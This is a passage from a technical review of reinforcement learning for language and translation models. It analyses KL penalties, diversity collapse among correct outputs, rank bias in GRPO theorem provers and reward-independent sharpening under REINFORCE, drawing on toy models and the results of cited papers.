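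On a tabular policy, the CoKL term would add $\beta(q_{\text{ref},i}-q_i)$ to the gradient for a correct output's logit. This amount isn't multiplied by $\pi_i$, so it still strongly raises the logit of a correct output whose probability has fallen almost to zero. The standard penalty, reverse KL, which puts the trained policy first, doesn't have this effect.

The experiment compared CoKL with five alternatives: no penalty, an entropy bonus, forward KL, reverse KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of KL). It used coefficients from 0.0005 to 0.3 and averaged the results over five random seeds. It measured the total probability of correct actions (Z), the share of correct actions found in 64 samples (coverage), and the conditional KL, $\mathrm{KL}(q_{\text{ref}}\|q)$. Coverage could not reach 100% even with a perfectly preserved q. At Z = 0.96, it would be at most about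 93% in the most even clusters and about half in the most uneven ones.

CoKL combined high accuracy with higher coverage and a smaller conditional KL than the alternatives, which either were less accurate or moved further from the starting division. When each method used the coefficient that brought it closest to Z = 0.96, CoKL had the highest coverage throughout training and a much lower conditional KL than the others. The paper plots these results as curves but gives no table of values.

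The updates covered every action, so the loss of correct actions cannot have come from groups that missed them. The optimum under the ordinary KL penalties doesn't explain the loss either. With a starting accuracy of 0.10, the optimum is at Z = 0.96 when β is about 0.19 for reverse KL and about 0.045 for forward KL, and the conditional KL is zero at both optima.

That leaves unfinished training and the shared network as possible causes. An update for one cluster changes the parameters that all the others use, which could move their divisions away from the reference. But a tabular policy can also be far from its optimum after many steps, as the example with β = 0.01 showed. The experiment had no version with separate logits for each cluster, so it cannot show how much of the loss came from sharing.

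The paper's language-model test addresses a different problem, forgetting. Three Qwen3 models were trained on mathematics and then on general chat, with the penalty applied to mathematics prompts during the chat stage to preserve their mathematical ability. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics test sets and a chat score from a separate reward model.

| Method during chat training | 0.6B: maths | 0.6B: chat | 1.7B: maths | 1.7B: chat | 4B: maths | 4B: chat |
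|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before chat training | 45.9% | −12.9 | 58.6% | −8.9 | 69.8% | −5.1 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 4.1% | 74.0 | 35.0% | 37.5 | 56.0% | 49.1 |
| Reverse KL | 34.4% | 61.1 | 41.2% | 38.3 | 23.6% | 37.3 |
| Forward KL | 35.8% | 67.6 | 52.1% | 36.6 | 62.3% | 50.0 |
| Forward KL, correct responses only | 36.8% | 69.3 | 52.2% | 36.7 | 62.2% | 51.1 |
| CoKL | 36.4% | 74.4 | 52.5% | 38.1 | 62.2% | 51.3 |

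CoKL retained about as much mathematical ability as the two forward-KL methods and scored higher on chat, though this lead nearly vanished at 4 billion parameters. Reverse KL may have done poorly at that size because its coefficient was tuned on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy depends on Z and not on q, so we can't tell from these scores whether CoKL preserved a variety of correct solutions in a language model, as it did in the toy environment.

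### A policy that sees only the previous token

Sharing parameters makes prompts interfere with one another. A policy can also be too simple to represent the ideal target, even with a single prompt and exact gradients, as in the toy model from Dymetman's *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A tabular policy has neither problem, because its logits are separate and can represent any distribution.

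The outputs are the 27 sequences of three tokens drawn from 0, 1 and 2. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match, as nine do. The base model chooses each token using all the earlier ones, and 35% of its outputs are valid. The trained policy is a bigram model, which chooses each token using only the one before it. Dymetman computed the objective and its gradient over all 27 sequences and ran 8,000 steps of gradient ascent for each β.

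The ideal target is the filtered model, which is the base model restricted to valid sequences and the limit of the optimum above as β approaches zero. It gives every valid sequence some probability. A bigram policy cannot do this without also giving invalid sequences some probability, because its distribution over the last token depends only on the middle token. If it can produce both 0-1-0 and 2-1-2, it can also produce the invalid sequences 0-1-2 and 2-1-0. A fully valid bigram policy must therefore pair each middle token with a single outer token, so it can produce at most three of the nine valid sequences.

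As β fell, validity rose towards 100% and the policy concentrated on fewer sequences. The entropy of the whole policy was about 3.1 nats for the base model and 2.0 for the filtered model.

| β | Entropy | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 0-0-0 (37%), with the rest spread widely |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 0-0-0 (63%), 1-1-1 (20%), 2-2-2 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0-0-0 (97%) |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0-0-0 (99.3%) |
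| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0-0-0 (99.6%) |

Dymetman repeated the experiment with eight random base models, whose validity ranged from 25% to 42%. At β = 0.02, the trained policies were valid 99.6% of the time on average, and their mean entropy was 0.23. The KL divergence from the filtered model to the trained policy averaged 5.86. Other bigram policies, chosen to minimise this divergence directly, averaged 0.95.

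But that closer policy was valid only 43% of the time, so few people would choose it over one that is valid 99.6% of the time. A second reference policy minimised total variation distance, which is the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. Its average distance from the filtered model was 0.36, compared with 0.70 for the trained policies. All invalid probability counts towards this distance, so this policy must have been valid at least 64% of the time on average. Both examples show that a bigram policy can be closer to the filtered model, but neither shows that it can have the same variety and still be fully valid.

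Dymetman attributes the collapse mainly to the narrow policy family. A bigram model can easily represent a policy that almost always produces one valid sequence, but it cannot represent the filtered model, so a small β pushes training towards the single sequence. This explains why the policy loses six of the nine valid sequences, but not why it keeps only one of the other three. A bigram policy can produce only the valid sequences 0-0-0, 1-1-1 and 2-2-2, in the base model's proportions. From the published figures, its KL from the base model would be about 1.7, compared with about 2.2 for a policy that always produces 0-0-0. The three-sequence policy therefore has a higher J at every positive β, but gradient ascent did not find it.

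A control that Dymetman describes in a remark supports this reading. A policy that used all the earlier tokens, and could therefore represent the filtered model, also collapsed at small β. Starting it from a solution found at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. Dymetman calls this an optimisation gap, in which the steep reward for validity drives the policy towards a single sequence before the penalty has much effect. The clearest evidence for an effect of the narrow family is the result at β = 0.2, where three sequences held 97% of the probability. The collapse to one sequence at smaller β looks more like the slow recovery in the tabular example.

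### Unequal strategies

When a policy is restricted, strategies can also earn different average rewards even though all correct texts earn the same reward. Suppose a model starts equally likely to use strategy A, which succeeds 90% of the time, and strategy B, which succeeds 80% of the time. If training can adjust the probability of every text separately, it removes the failures from both strategies, and at small β the probability of correct texts is split 53 to 47 between A and B. If training can only change how often the model uses each strategy, and not how often each succeeds, their average rewards stay at 0.9 and 0.8. At β = 0.01, the optimal policy is then $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely to use A as B.

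Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a general result of the second kind. If each strategy has a fixed effective reward and the best strategy's reward is far enough above the others relative to β, a KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty cannot stop the optimum from concentrating on that strategy. The theorem doesn't apply to equally rewarded outputs in a tabular policy. How well it describes language models depends on how far training can improve a weaker strategy instead of abandoning it. In their experiments on Qwen and Phi models, accuracy eventually fell abruptly under GRPO with either penalty, which is a different failure from the collapse of q.

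### KL penalties in language models

GX-Chen and colleagues ran a test close to the tabular case. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with a reward for producing either "1" or "2" in the required format, using several random seeds and KL coefficients from 0.001 upwards. In most runs the model learned the format, but in all except one it settled on a single answer, usually 1, which the base model was already more likely to produce.

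The formula for the optimum keeps the ratio of 1s to 2s the same as in the base model, so it doesn't predict this unless the base model's preference was already extreme. It also cannot explain any run that settled on 2, since the penalty never reverses a preference between equally rewarded answers. Sampling noise or unfinished training could explain both outcomes. With the anchor-based reward, many runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often.

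d'Aliberti and colleagues varied the KL coefficient for Qwen2.5-0.5B on their multi-solution tasks. A larger β preserved more diversity among correct answers but usually lowered pass@8. At the tabular optimum, diversity within the correct set would have been the same at every β, so the dependence on β is further evidence that training stops short of that optimum or cannot reach it.

At equal diversity, the KL penalty had lower pass@8 on average than storing each solution and retraining on it. The penalty did better only on the programming task and a task about choosing ingredients, where the base model's answers were already varied enough. This fits the formula, under which a penalty can keep the base model's variety but cannot add to it.

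Dymetman suggests replacing the penalty with an objective that targets the filtered model directly and rewards a policy for covering all of it. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, applied this approach to a theorem-proving language model and achieved higher coverage than earlier methods.

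## A small neural network with 128 actions

He et al. built their toy model after using GRPO to train a language model to prove theorems. Training had raised the prover's pass@k at small k but lowered it at the largest k, and they wanted to isolate the problem and test remedies using little compute.

The prover was DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, which writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. Xin, Ren and colleagues (2024) released it in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, along with a version they trained further with GRPO. For their own training, He and colleagues copied most of that paper's settings, including 32 attempts per theorem and a KL coefficient of 0.02, but cut the learning rate to a fifth because the original value made training unstable. They trained on 9,600 theorems, using each once, and kept 200 others for testing.

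### Which proofs gain probability

Suppose training multiplies the success rate on every theorem by 1.2. If the model already proves a theorem half the time, pass@1 rises from 50% to 60% and pass@512 stays near 100%. If it succeeds once in 512 attempts on average, pass@1 barely changes, but pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%. He et al. conclude that training must raise the probability of rare correct proofs to improve pass@k at large k.

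To see whether GRPO did this, they took the first 800 training theorems and ranked the 32 sampled proofs of each from most to least likely under the initial model. The uplift rate at rank j is the share of correct proofs at that rank whose probability was higher at the end of training than at the start:

$$u_j=\frac{\#\{\text{correct proofs at rank } j \text{ with } \pi_{\text{end}}>\pi_{\text{start}}\}}{\#\{\text{correct proofs at rank } j\}}$$

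Correct proofs that were more likely at the start gained probability more often, and the rarest almost never did. He et al. call this pattern rank bias.

The uplift rate mixes easy theorems with hard ones. A rare proof of an easy theorem adds nothing to pass@512, because the model will find some other proof anyway. Pass@k at large k depends on whether correct proofs became more likely for the theorems that the model seldom solved, and the paper doesn't report the rate separately for those theorems.

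It is also an indirect measure of what GRPO does with a given proof. Each theorem came up once in 600 batches of 16, so nearly all the updates between the two measurements came from other theorems. General sharpening would produce the same slope without any reward. For example, squaring the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rescaling them gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so only the most likely output gains. The same plot for wrong proofs would show how much of the slope comes from sharpening, but the paper plots only correct ones.

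### The toy and its stricter test

In the toy, a state s takes the place of the prompt. It is a list of ten numbers. Each of the 128 possible actions has a hidden vector $v_a$, also of ten numbers, chosen at random and then fixed. The reward depends on a threshold τ:

$$R(s,a)=1\ \text{ if }\ s\cdot v_a\ge\tau,\ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

A two-layer neural network takes the state as input and outputs a probability for each action. It is not given the hidden vectors, so it has to learn from rewards which actions suit which states. He et al. trained it with GRPO for 200 steps at τ = 1 and measured pass@k for k from 1 to 32.

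At the training threshold, pass rates rose for every k. At test thresholds of 4 and 5, the same network's pass@32 fell during training. The uplift rates had the same slope as in the prover, with correct actions that were already likely gaining probability more often than unlikely correct ones.

Fewer actions count as correct at the higher thresholds. The paper doesn't give the distributions of the states and vectors, but if both are standard normal, an average state has about 47 correct actions at τ = 1, 12 at τ = 4 and 7 at τ = 5. Training used τ = 1, so it rewarded all 47, including those 7, and gave the same reward whether an action barely passed or passed easily.

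Collapse of q can therefore lower pass@k in this test, although it can't when the reward stays the same. Suppose 47 actions in a state pass at τ = 1, and 7 of those also pass at τ = 5. A policy that chooses evenly among all 128 actions has a 5.5% chance of success at τ = 5 in a single attempt and an 84% chance of at least one success in 32. Now suppose training moves all the probability onto one of the 47 rewarded actions, picked at random. The policy then always succeeds at τ = 1. At τ = 5, pass@1 rises to 15% on average, but pass@32 falls to the same 15% because the policy repeats one action on every attempt.

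This is an extreme case, and a shared network could behave differently. An action that passes easily in one state also tends to pass in similar states, so training might favour the actions that pass the stricter test. The fall in pass@32 suggests that any such benefit was too small to offset the concentration.

Lean applied the same standard to the prover in training and testing, and the loss at large k still appeared on new theorems. In the toy, keeping the standard unchanged produced no loss. Raising the threshold is closer to the robustness question from the beginning, in which some correct outputs stop working after training. A closer model of the prover would train and test at τ = 5, so that success was rare from the start but correct rare actions were still rewarded.

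### The optimiser and the objective

He et al. attribute rank bias to the optimiser, not to GRPO's objective. The objective multiplies each sample's advantage by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Raising a proof's probability by 20% adds the same amount to the objective whether the proof starts at 0.001 or 0.1, but it takes only 0.0002 of probability from other outputs in the first case, compared with 0.02 in the second. If anything, the objective should favour improving rare proofs.

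That is right for a single group in which every proof appears once. On a tabular policy, GRPO would then raise the logits of all the correct samples equally. But over many groups, likely outputs receive more updates, and the most likely one increases its lead, as described earlier. In the earlier worked example, a correct output gains probability from the first exact update only if its starting probability is above 0.198.

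Training on the same reward with the natural gradient doesn't produce this drift, so in that sense the bias comes from the update rule. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) draws the same contrast between the two gradients for self-consistency training, which rewards an answer for agreeing with the model's other answers.

With only 128 actions, samples often repeat, which could well explain the toy's rank bias. *ReCo* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same explanation for language models, although long texts rarely repeat exactly. Lean proofs are short enough for some repetition, and the number of different proofs per batch fell during default GRPO training. Shared parameters may also favor common styles of proof, if an update on one proof raises the probability of similar ones.

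Two other proposed causes don't account for the measured slope. In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) prove that unlikely correct responses are at a disadvantage because training often fails to sample them, but the uplift rate covers only proofs that the model did sample. They also prove that a correct response gains probability in proportion to what it had before, which they call a reinforcement bias, but proportional gains leave q unchanged.

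He and colleagues used the toy to reproduce the slope and to try a remedy. The reproduction shows that the rank bias they had seen in the prover doesn't depend on text, long sequences or anything peculiar to Lean. They did not test their explanation by changing the optimiser, so the cause remains open. The toy was well suited to such a test, because an average over 128 actions is easy to compute exactly. They could have compared exact updates with sampled ones, the ordinary gradient with the natural one, or the network with a table of separate logits.

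### Rewarding unlikely proofs

The remedy, the unlikeliness reward, lowers the reward for correct samples that are already likely. In a group of N samples, the reward becomes

$$r_i=R_i\Big(1-\beta_{\text{rank}}\,\frac{N-\text{rank}_i}{N}\Big)$$

where $\text{rank}_i$ is 0 for the likeliest sample and N − 1 for the rarest. (The paper also numbers the ranks from 1 in one place, which makes little difference.) With the paper's setting of $\beta_{\text{rank}}=0.25$, a correct proof earns between 0.75 and just under 1, and a wrong one still earns 0. In a group of four with three correct proofs, the rewards and advantages might be:

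| Proof, from likeliest to rarest | Correct | New reward | Advantage with the new reward | Advantage under GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.75 | +0.29 | +0.58 |
| B | no | 0 | −1.70 | −1.73 |
| C | yes | 0.88 | +0.62 | +0.58 |
| D | yes | 0.94 | +0.79 | +0.58 |

The rarest correct proof now gets 2.7 times the advantage of the most likely one. The method uses ranks instead of probabilities, so a single very improbable text can't get nearly all the extra credit, as it can in UCPO. But like UCPO, the method compares whole texts rather than strategies.

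On theorems that the model solves most of the time, He and colleagues' method lowers the probability of the model's likeliest proofs, even when they are correct. They say that correctness still determines whether each sample's probability goes up or down, because they skip groups in which all samples succeed or all fail, but this doesn't hold in large groups with few failures. Suppose 31 of 32 proofs are correct and the wrong one is the least likely. The likeliest correct proof gets a reward of 0.75, which is below the group's average of 0.84, so its advantage is −0.54 instead of GRPO's +0.18. The 12 likeliest correct proofs all get negative advantages.

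This may be how the method restores variety. When He and colleagues trained the prover with the unlikeliness reward and a second optimisation pass, the number of different proofs per step fell at first and then recovered. Without the reward, it kept falling. In the toy, the reward made the uplift rates much more even, increased the policy's entropy and improved pass@32 at τ = 5. But Gai and colleagues found the reward weaker than their own method on mathematics in ordinary language.

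### More passes over each batch

He and colleagues also found that taking several gradient steps on the same batch helped rare proofs, which they attribute to clipping. GRPO stops raising a correct sample's probability once it has grown by a set fraction, typically 20%. Clipping has no effect on the first step, when the new and old probabilities are still equal, but it can on later steps. If the first step raises a likely proof's probability by 25% and a rare one's by 5%, the second step raises only the rare one's.

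The uplift rates only partly support this account. With two or three training passes, rare correct proofs gained probability more often, but so did likely ones, which still gained more often than rare ones. More training on every sample could have produced that result without shifting effort towards rare proofs.

Other researchers found that extra steps reduced variety. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), which covers a family of reasoning models, tested two and four gradient steps per batch on a 7-billion-parameter model. Entropy collapsed faster than with one step and test scores ended lower, whether the extra steps came from reusing samples or from splitting the batch.

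Jin and colleagues found that extra steps made entropy fall faster when the upper clipping limit was 20% and rise faster when it was 28%. Average pass@64 fell as the number of steps increased. *DAPO* (2025) explains why the usual 20% limit can hold back rare choices when it applies to single tokens. A token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping stops it, while a token at 0.9 never reaches its limit of 1.08 because a probability can't exceed 1. In practice, the tokens that hit the limit had an average probability below 0.2.

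He and colleagues present their argument using one ratio for each whole proof, which hides this asymmetry between tokens. Their runs with extra passes also had a KL coefficient of 0.10, while the Skywork comparison had no KL penalty. The benefit they found may depend on that penalty or on the short training run. Even in their setting, training became unstable at four passes. Each pass also added about 70 seconds to the roughly 120 seconds needed to generate and check a batch.

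### Results in theorem proving

During training, He and colleagues counted the theorems that the model proved in at least one of its 32 attempts. Each theorem came up only once, so the model had not trained on it before those attempts.

| Training | Passes per batch | KL coefficient | Theorems solved, out of 9,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7,707 |
| Default GRPO | 1 | 0.02 | 7,860 |
| Extra pass | 2 | 0.10 | 8,008 |
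| Two extra passes | 3 | 0.10 | 8,006 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 1 | 0.10 | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward and extra pass | 2 | 0.10 | 8,065 |

The best variant solved 205 more theorems than default GRPO, or about 2% of the total. This gap is probably real, because random sampling of proofs would give each count a standard deviation of at most about 40. The differences among the four improved variants are too small to rank them. The standard deviation doesn't include variation between training runs.

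All four improved variants had a KL penalty five times as strong as the default's, so part of their lead could come from the penalty. He and colleagues ran a control with the stronger penalty and no other change. On the 200 test theorems, it prevented the loss in pass@k at large k but brought no substantial improvement over the untrained model, and its uplift rates for rare proofs stayed low. The unlikeliness reward and the extra passes both raised pass@k further at large k, though the reward lowered it slightly at k = 1 and k = 2. The control has no published count on the 9,600 theorems, so the penalty's share of the 205 is unknown.

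These curves rest on little data at large k. He and colleagues generated 512 proofs per theorem and split them into blocks of k to estimate pass@k, so pass@512 comes from a single block per theorem. With 200 theorems, solving one more raises pass@512 by half a percentage point.

They then trained their best variant on a larger set of 11,000 theorems and compared it with the version that Xin and colleagues had trained with ordinary GRPO:

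| Model | Pass@128 on miniF2F (competition problems) | Pass@128 on the 200 test theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 49.2% | 83.1% |
| Ordinary GRPO, by Xin and colleagues | 51.2% | 87.5% |
| Unlikeliness reward and extra pass | 50.6% | 88.8% |

Ordinary GRPO improved pass@128 on both sets. Xin and colleagues reported gains at every k they tested and described this as a real improvement in ability. They used the higher learning rate and trained on about 4,500 theorems that the model could prove some of the time. Some of these theorems came from the same collections as the 200 test theorems, so there may be some overlap, but this doesn't explain the gain on miniF2F's separate test problems. Rank bias under default GRPO therefore doesn't always reduce pass@128, though a loss could still appear beyond 128 attempts.

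Yang's analysis of mathematics in ordinary language is also evidence against the idea that training generally neglects rare correct answers. Of the problems that the base model solved only once in 128 to 256 attempts, those that the trained model could still solve typically became two to seven times easier. On average, performance on hard problems improved. The trained model lost a few problems to a repeated wrong answer, and for most of these, starting it off with as many as 4,096 tokens of a correct solution didn't help. An unlikeliness reward couldn't help with these problems either, because it has an effect only when a correct answer appears in the group. He et al. don't report what their prover wrote on the theorems it lost, so repeated wrong proofs could have caused some of those losses too.

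## A translation toy whose predictions were tested and disputed

Before anyone trained language models to reason with GRPO, researchers used reinforcement learning to improve translation models. They usually scored translations with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's words match a reference translation. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) used a toy softmax environment to work out what this training changes. They concluded that it mostly sharpens the model's existing preferences and that the reward may hardly matter. The paper appeared at a conference in 2020 and drew a detailed reply a year later. Both papers describe small translation models that are now outdated, but together they show how a toy's predictions can fail in a real system.

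### One token out of 30,715

The toy imitates the last step of a translation model, where it chooses one token. The policy is a tabular softmax over a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens. Its starting logits come from a real translation model, recorded at 1,000 points while it translated a standard test set. The target token earns a reward of 2, the ten tokens most likely at the start earn 1 each, and all others earn 0. This setup represents a model that already translates fairly well but often misses the best word.

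Choshen and colleagues trained the policy with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm that multiplies each sample's gradient by its reward. Their version had no baseline. They ran it 100 times for 50,000 steps, with some longer runs. Entropy fell from about 3 to about 0.001 in 100,000 steps, so the policy ended up choosing the same token almost every time.

The best policy here always chooses the target and has an entropy of zero, so low entropy isn't a fault in itself. The problem was that the wrong token usually ended up most likely. The target became the most likely token within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second place. When it started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps, which is roughly the number Choshen and colleagues estimated for a real training run.

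Choshen and colleagues also tried a constant reward of 1 for every token. They drew 10,000 starting distributions and updated each once. Average entropy fell from 2.90 to 2.85, and the most likely token gained probability far more often than it lost probability. They called this sharpening the peakiness effect.

### How a constant reward sharpens a policy

With a constant reward, every policy earns the same, so the exact gradient is zero. But a sampled update without a baseline isn't zero, because it reinforces whatever the policy happened to draw.

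Suppose there are two outputs, A with probability 0.6 and B with 0.4. Each step draws one sample, gives it a reward of 1 and uses a step size of 0.1. Drawing A raises A's logit by 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 and lowers B's by the same amount, so the gap between them widens by 0.08. Drawing B narrows the gap by 0.12.

| Output drawn | Chance | Change in the gap | New probability of A | New entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
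| A | 60% | +0.08 | 0.619 | 0.6645 |
| B | 40% | −0.12 | 0.571 | 0.6831 |
| Average | | 0 | 0.600 | 0.6719 |

The gap doesn't change on average, which agrees with the zero gradient. But entropy falls by 0.001 on average from its starting value of 0.6730, because it is a curved function of the gap. Near this starting point, widening the gap lowers entropy more than an equally likely narrowing raises it.

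The effect builds up because the size of the steps depends on the policy. If A has probability p, a typical step changes the gap by $2\eta\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is about 0.10 at p = 0.6 and 0.02 at p = 0.99. The policy changes quickly while the two outputs are balanced and slows down when one dominates. After enough steps, most runs will therefore give one output a probability close to 1, although which output that is depends partly on chance.

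Once the leading output's probability exceeds 0.824, the average step slightly raises entropy instead of lowering it. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li et al., 2025) derives the same threshold for a two-output policy trained on random rewards.

A baseline of 1 removes the effect, since every advantage is then zero. GRPO's centred advantages are also zero when the reward is constant, so such a reward cannot sharpen a policy under GRPO.

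The baseline also matters when rewards are informative, even though it doesn't change the average update. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) trained a policy on three outputs with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, using sampled natural-gradient steps. They compared baselines 0.5 below and 0.5 above the value that minimises variance, which gave the updates equal variance. With the higher baseline, all 15 runs reached the best output. With the lower one, some runs settled on the output with reward 0.7. A low baseline makes most advantages positive, so the policy tends to repeat whatever it has just done, which Chung and colleagues call committal behaviour.

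### Why the target stays behind

The missing baseline doesn't explain why the target rose so slowly on average. The exact update has the same problem. With several reward levels, it changes each logit by

$$\Delta z_i=\eta\,\pi_i\,(R_i-J)$$

where J is the policy's expected reward. At first, the many tokens that earn nothing can keep J below 1. A token with a reward of 1 is then better than average, and if it is much more likely than the target, its logit rises faster. The target has the larger reward, but the factor $\pi_i$ outweighs it.

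A simplified version of the toy shows how much this matters. In it, one leading token earns a reward of 1, the target earns 2, and tens of thousands of tokens with a combined probability of 30% earn nothing. The figures below come from solving the equations for η = 0.1, not from a published experiment. The last column uses the exact natural gradient, which has no factor $\pi_i$.

| Target's starting probability | Its lowest probability during training | Steps until it leads | Steps with the natural gradient |
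|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | about 120 | 18 |
| 3% | 0.09% | about 20,000 | 31 |
| 2% | 0.0009% | about 2 million | 35 |

A target that starts at 3% loses nearly all its probability while the leading token gains probability at the expense of the unrewarded ones. The target recovers only after the unrewarded tokens have almost disappeared and J has risen above 1. Starting at 2% instead of 3% makes the wait for recovery 100 times longer. This fits the sharp difference that Choshen and colleagues saw between a target in second place and one further down.

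The target is stuck because the training uses the ordinary gradient on separate logits and the reward also favours the tokens that are already most probable. An exact natural gradient avoids the long wait, but sampled natural-gradient steps can still commit to the wrong output, as they did in the runs by Chung and colleagues.

### The test on a translation system

Choshen and colleagues then trained a German–English translation model with REINFORCE. They set each token's reward by having the model finish the sentence several times and averaging the BLEU scores. Average entropy fell from 3.45 across 1,000 contexts sampled before training to 2.82 across another 1,000 sampled afterwards. BLEU rose from 30.31 to 30.73.

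They repeated the training with a constant reward of 1, and BLEU rose to 30.72. Several other reward functions gave scores between 30.73 and 30.84. They reasoned that the gain may come from sharpening, since a reward that does not depend on quality brought almost the same gain. They wrote only that improvements "may partially result from reward-independent factors".

Two other observations supported the same conclusion. Subtracting a constant from the rewards to make their average zero stopped the translation model from improving, although it made learning faster in the toy. Training also changed the ranking of tokens roughly as the toy had predicted. The correct token ranked first more often and second less often, with little consistent change in the rest of the top ten. When the original model didn't rank the correct token first, it ranked it fourth or lower about half the time, so if the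 toy was right, training would leave many errors uncorrected.

Sharpening alone doesn't fully explain the result, though. If every token keeps its rank, a model that always picks the most likely next token will produce the same translation, however sharp its distribution. Beam search, which keeps several partial translations and compares their total probabilities, can give a different result after sharpening. But the constant reward also moved more correct tokens into first place, which sharpening alone can't do.

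A constant reward may have improved some rankings because the model shared parameters across sentences, so reinforcing a word in one sentence could have made it more likely in others. The toy could not have shown this effect because it trained each distribution separately.

### When the reward mattered

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, suspected that the original test had left the model too little to learn from the reward. Choshen and colleagues had used the same WMT2015 dataset for pretraining and reinforcement learning, so the model had already learned from the correct translations.

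Kiegeland and Kreutzer therefore compared two setups. In the first, they pretrained a German–English model on IWSLT14, a collection of translated talks, and continued with reinforcement learning on the same data. In the second, they pretrained on WMT15, which is larger and more general, so the model had to adapt to a new domain during reinforcement learning on IWSLT14. They tested both models on IWSLT14 and repeated each reinforcement-learning run three times. The BLEU scores below are for translations made by always choosing the most likely next token.

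| Training | BLEU, same domain | BLEU, new domain |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 33.49 | 19.74 |
| Constant reward | 33.53 | 19.74 |
| BLEU reward, no baseline | 33.84 | 22.34 |
| BLEU reward, rescaled to run from −0.5 to 0.5 | 33.91 | 23.23 |
| BLEU reward, with a baseline | 34.20 | 24.31 |
| Minimum risk training | 34.52 | 26.98 |

In the same domain, the BLEU reward without a baseline gained 0.35 points, which made it hard to tell a useful reward from a useless one. In the new domain it gained 2.60. The two gains aren't strictly comparable, because the learning rate was ten times as high in the new domain. But the constant-reward runs there used the same high rate and their scores got worse during training, and the 19.74 in the table is the score of the pretrained model. With the rate cut to a tenth, a constant reward gained only 0.09.

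Sharpening occurred, as the toy had predicted, but it didn't determine translation quality. In the new domain, the constant reward made the model more confident but less accurate. It raised the average probability of the most likely token by 0.52, more than any other reinforcement-learning method did, and lowered the average probability of the correct token by 0.12. The BLEU reward without a baseline raised the average probability of the most likely token by 0.40 and that of the correct token by 0.10.

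The baseline was a running average of past rewards, so training could make translations that scored below it less likely. Using this baseline added almost 2 points in the new domain, which contradicts the finding by Choshen and colleagues that centring the reward prevented learning. They had subtracted a constant and used data the model had already been trained on, and either difference could explain the conflict.

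Minimum risk training has a baseline built in. It draws several translations, here five, and compares them with one another. If $r_i$ is the reward of translation i and $Q_i$ its weight within the group, the gradient can be written as

$$\alpha\sum_i Q_i\,(r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla\log P(y_i),\qquad \bar r=\sum_i Q_i r_i$$

where $Q_i$ is proportional to $P(y_i)^{\alpha}$. Kiegeland and Kreutzer set α to 0.005, which makes the weights nearly equal, so $\bar r$ is close to the group's average reward. The method resembles GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, and a constant reward would again produce no update.

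Minimum risk training recovered 85% of the gain from ordinary supervised training on the new domain's reference translations, which scored 28.25. Some of its lead over the single-sample methods probably comes from using five translations per update. Choshen and colleagues had also tested minimum risk training in their toy, with 20 samples per step. Comparing samples with one another removed most of the sharpening there, but the target still became the most probable output only if it had started as the second most probable.

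### Low-ranked tokens can move up

Kiegeland and Kreutzer also checked whether training can promote a correct token that the model initially ranks low. They counted how often the correct token held each rank before and after training in the same domain. Both the baseline and a higher sampling temperature, which makes the model sample unlikely tokens more often, moved more correct tokens out of the lowest ranks. The toy had no baseline in its REINFORCE runs and no added exploration.

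However, BLEU in the new domain fell as exploration increased, from 23.27 at a temperature of 0.8 to 22.34 at 1.0 and 21.26 at 1.2. In the same domain, the three scores were within 0.1 of one another. Exploration can explain some of the movement in rank, but not the large gains from informative rewards.

The toy's separate logits are another likely reason its prediction failed. In the toy, a token gains from a reward only when the policy samples that token in that distribution. Real training rarely samples from the same context more than a few times, as Choshen and colleagues note, so nearly all of a token's improvement must come from updates made in other contexts.

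Shared parameters also make learning rates hard to compare. Choshen and colleagues had to use a rate of at least 0.1 in the toy, about a thousand times the usual rate for translation models, and took this as a sign that the toy was optimistic. But in a network, each update changes many parameters that affect the same logit. These small changes can add up, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean slower learning.

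Several members of the original group followed up on the idea of sharing in *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation* (Yehudai, Choshen and colleagues, 2022). In their new toy, a neural network chooses among 4,000 outputs, made up of ten actions copied 400 times each. Only two of the ten actions can earn a reward. When all copies of an action started with the same output weights, the network learned faster, because it also learned about the other copies when one was rewarded. Keeping those weights fixed made learning faster still. The starting weights showed which outputs were equivalent but gave no information about which were correct.

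They tested the same idea on translation into English from German, Czech, Russian and Turkish. They used fixed output weights from BERT, a language model trained on far more text, whose weights place related words closer together. The average score was 1.5 BLEU points higher than after ordinary reinforcement learning, but about 1.1 points of that lead existed before reinforcement learning began. The gain from reinforcement learning itself rose from 0.2 to 0.6 points, and it promoted more of the correct tokens that had started with low ranks.

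Cutting the vocabulary from 17,000–31,000 tokens to 1,000 had a larger effect, raising that gain from 0.3 to 1.2 points on average. In principle this also fits the toy, where unrewarded tokens hold the target back. But the models with small vocabularies started about 1 to 3 points lower, so they had more to learn, and they were still worse than the others after training.

### Sharpening and reward in later models

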